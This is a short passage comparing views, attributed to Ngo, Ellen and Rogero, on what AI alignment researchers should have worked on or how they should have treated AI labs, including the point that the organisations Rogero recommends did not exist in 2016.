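Ngo's principles would have led more people to study how intelligence and neural networks work, whether or not the results were immediately useful. He favors work on agent foundations, now aimed at aligning systems built from neural networks, and admires Owain Evans's experiments. He also praises Chris Olah's early interpretability research, much of it done at labs. Under Ngo's principles, anyone who joined a lab should have been willing to criticize it publicly and to say in advance what would change their mind.

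Ellen thinks the whole community should have withheld its support from the labs. Rogero recommends that people go into policy or join organizations such as METR, Apollo, Redwood and ARC. None of those four existed in 2016, and former OpenAI researchers founded two of them. A researcher following his advice then would have had to choose among MIRI, a university and a new organization with no funding yet.
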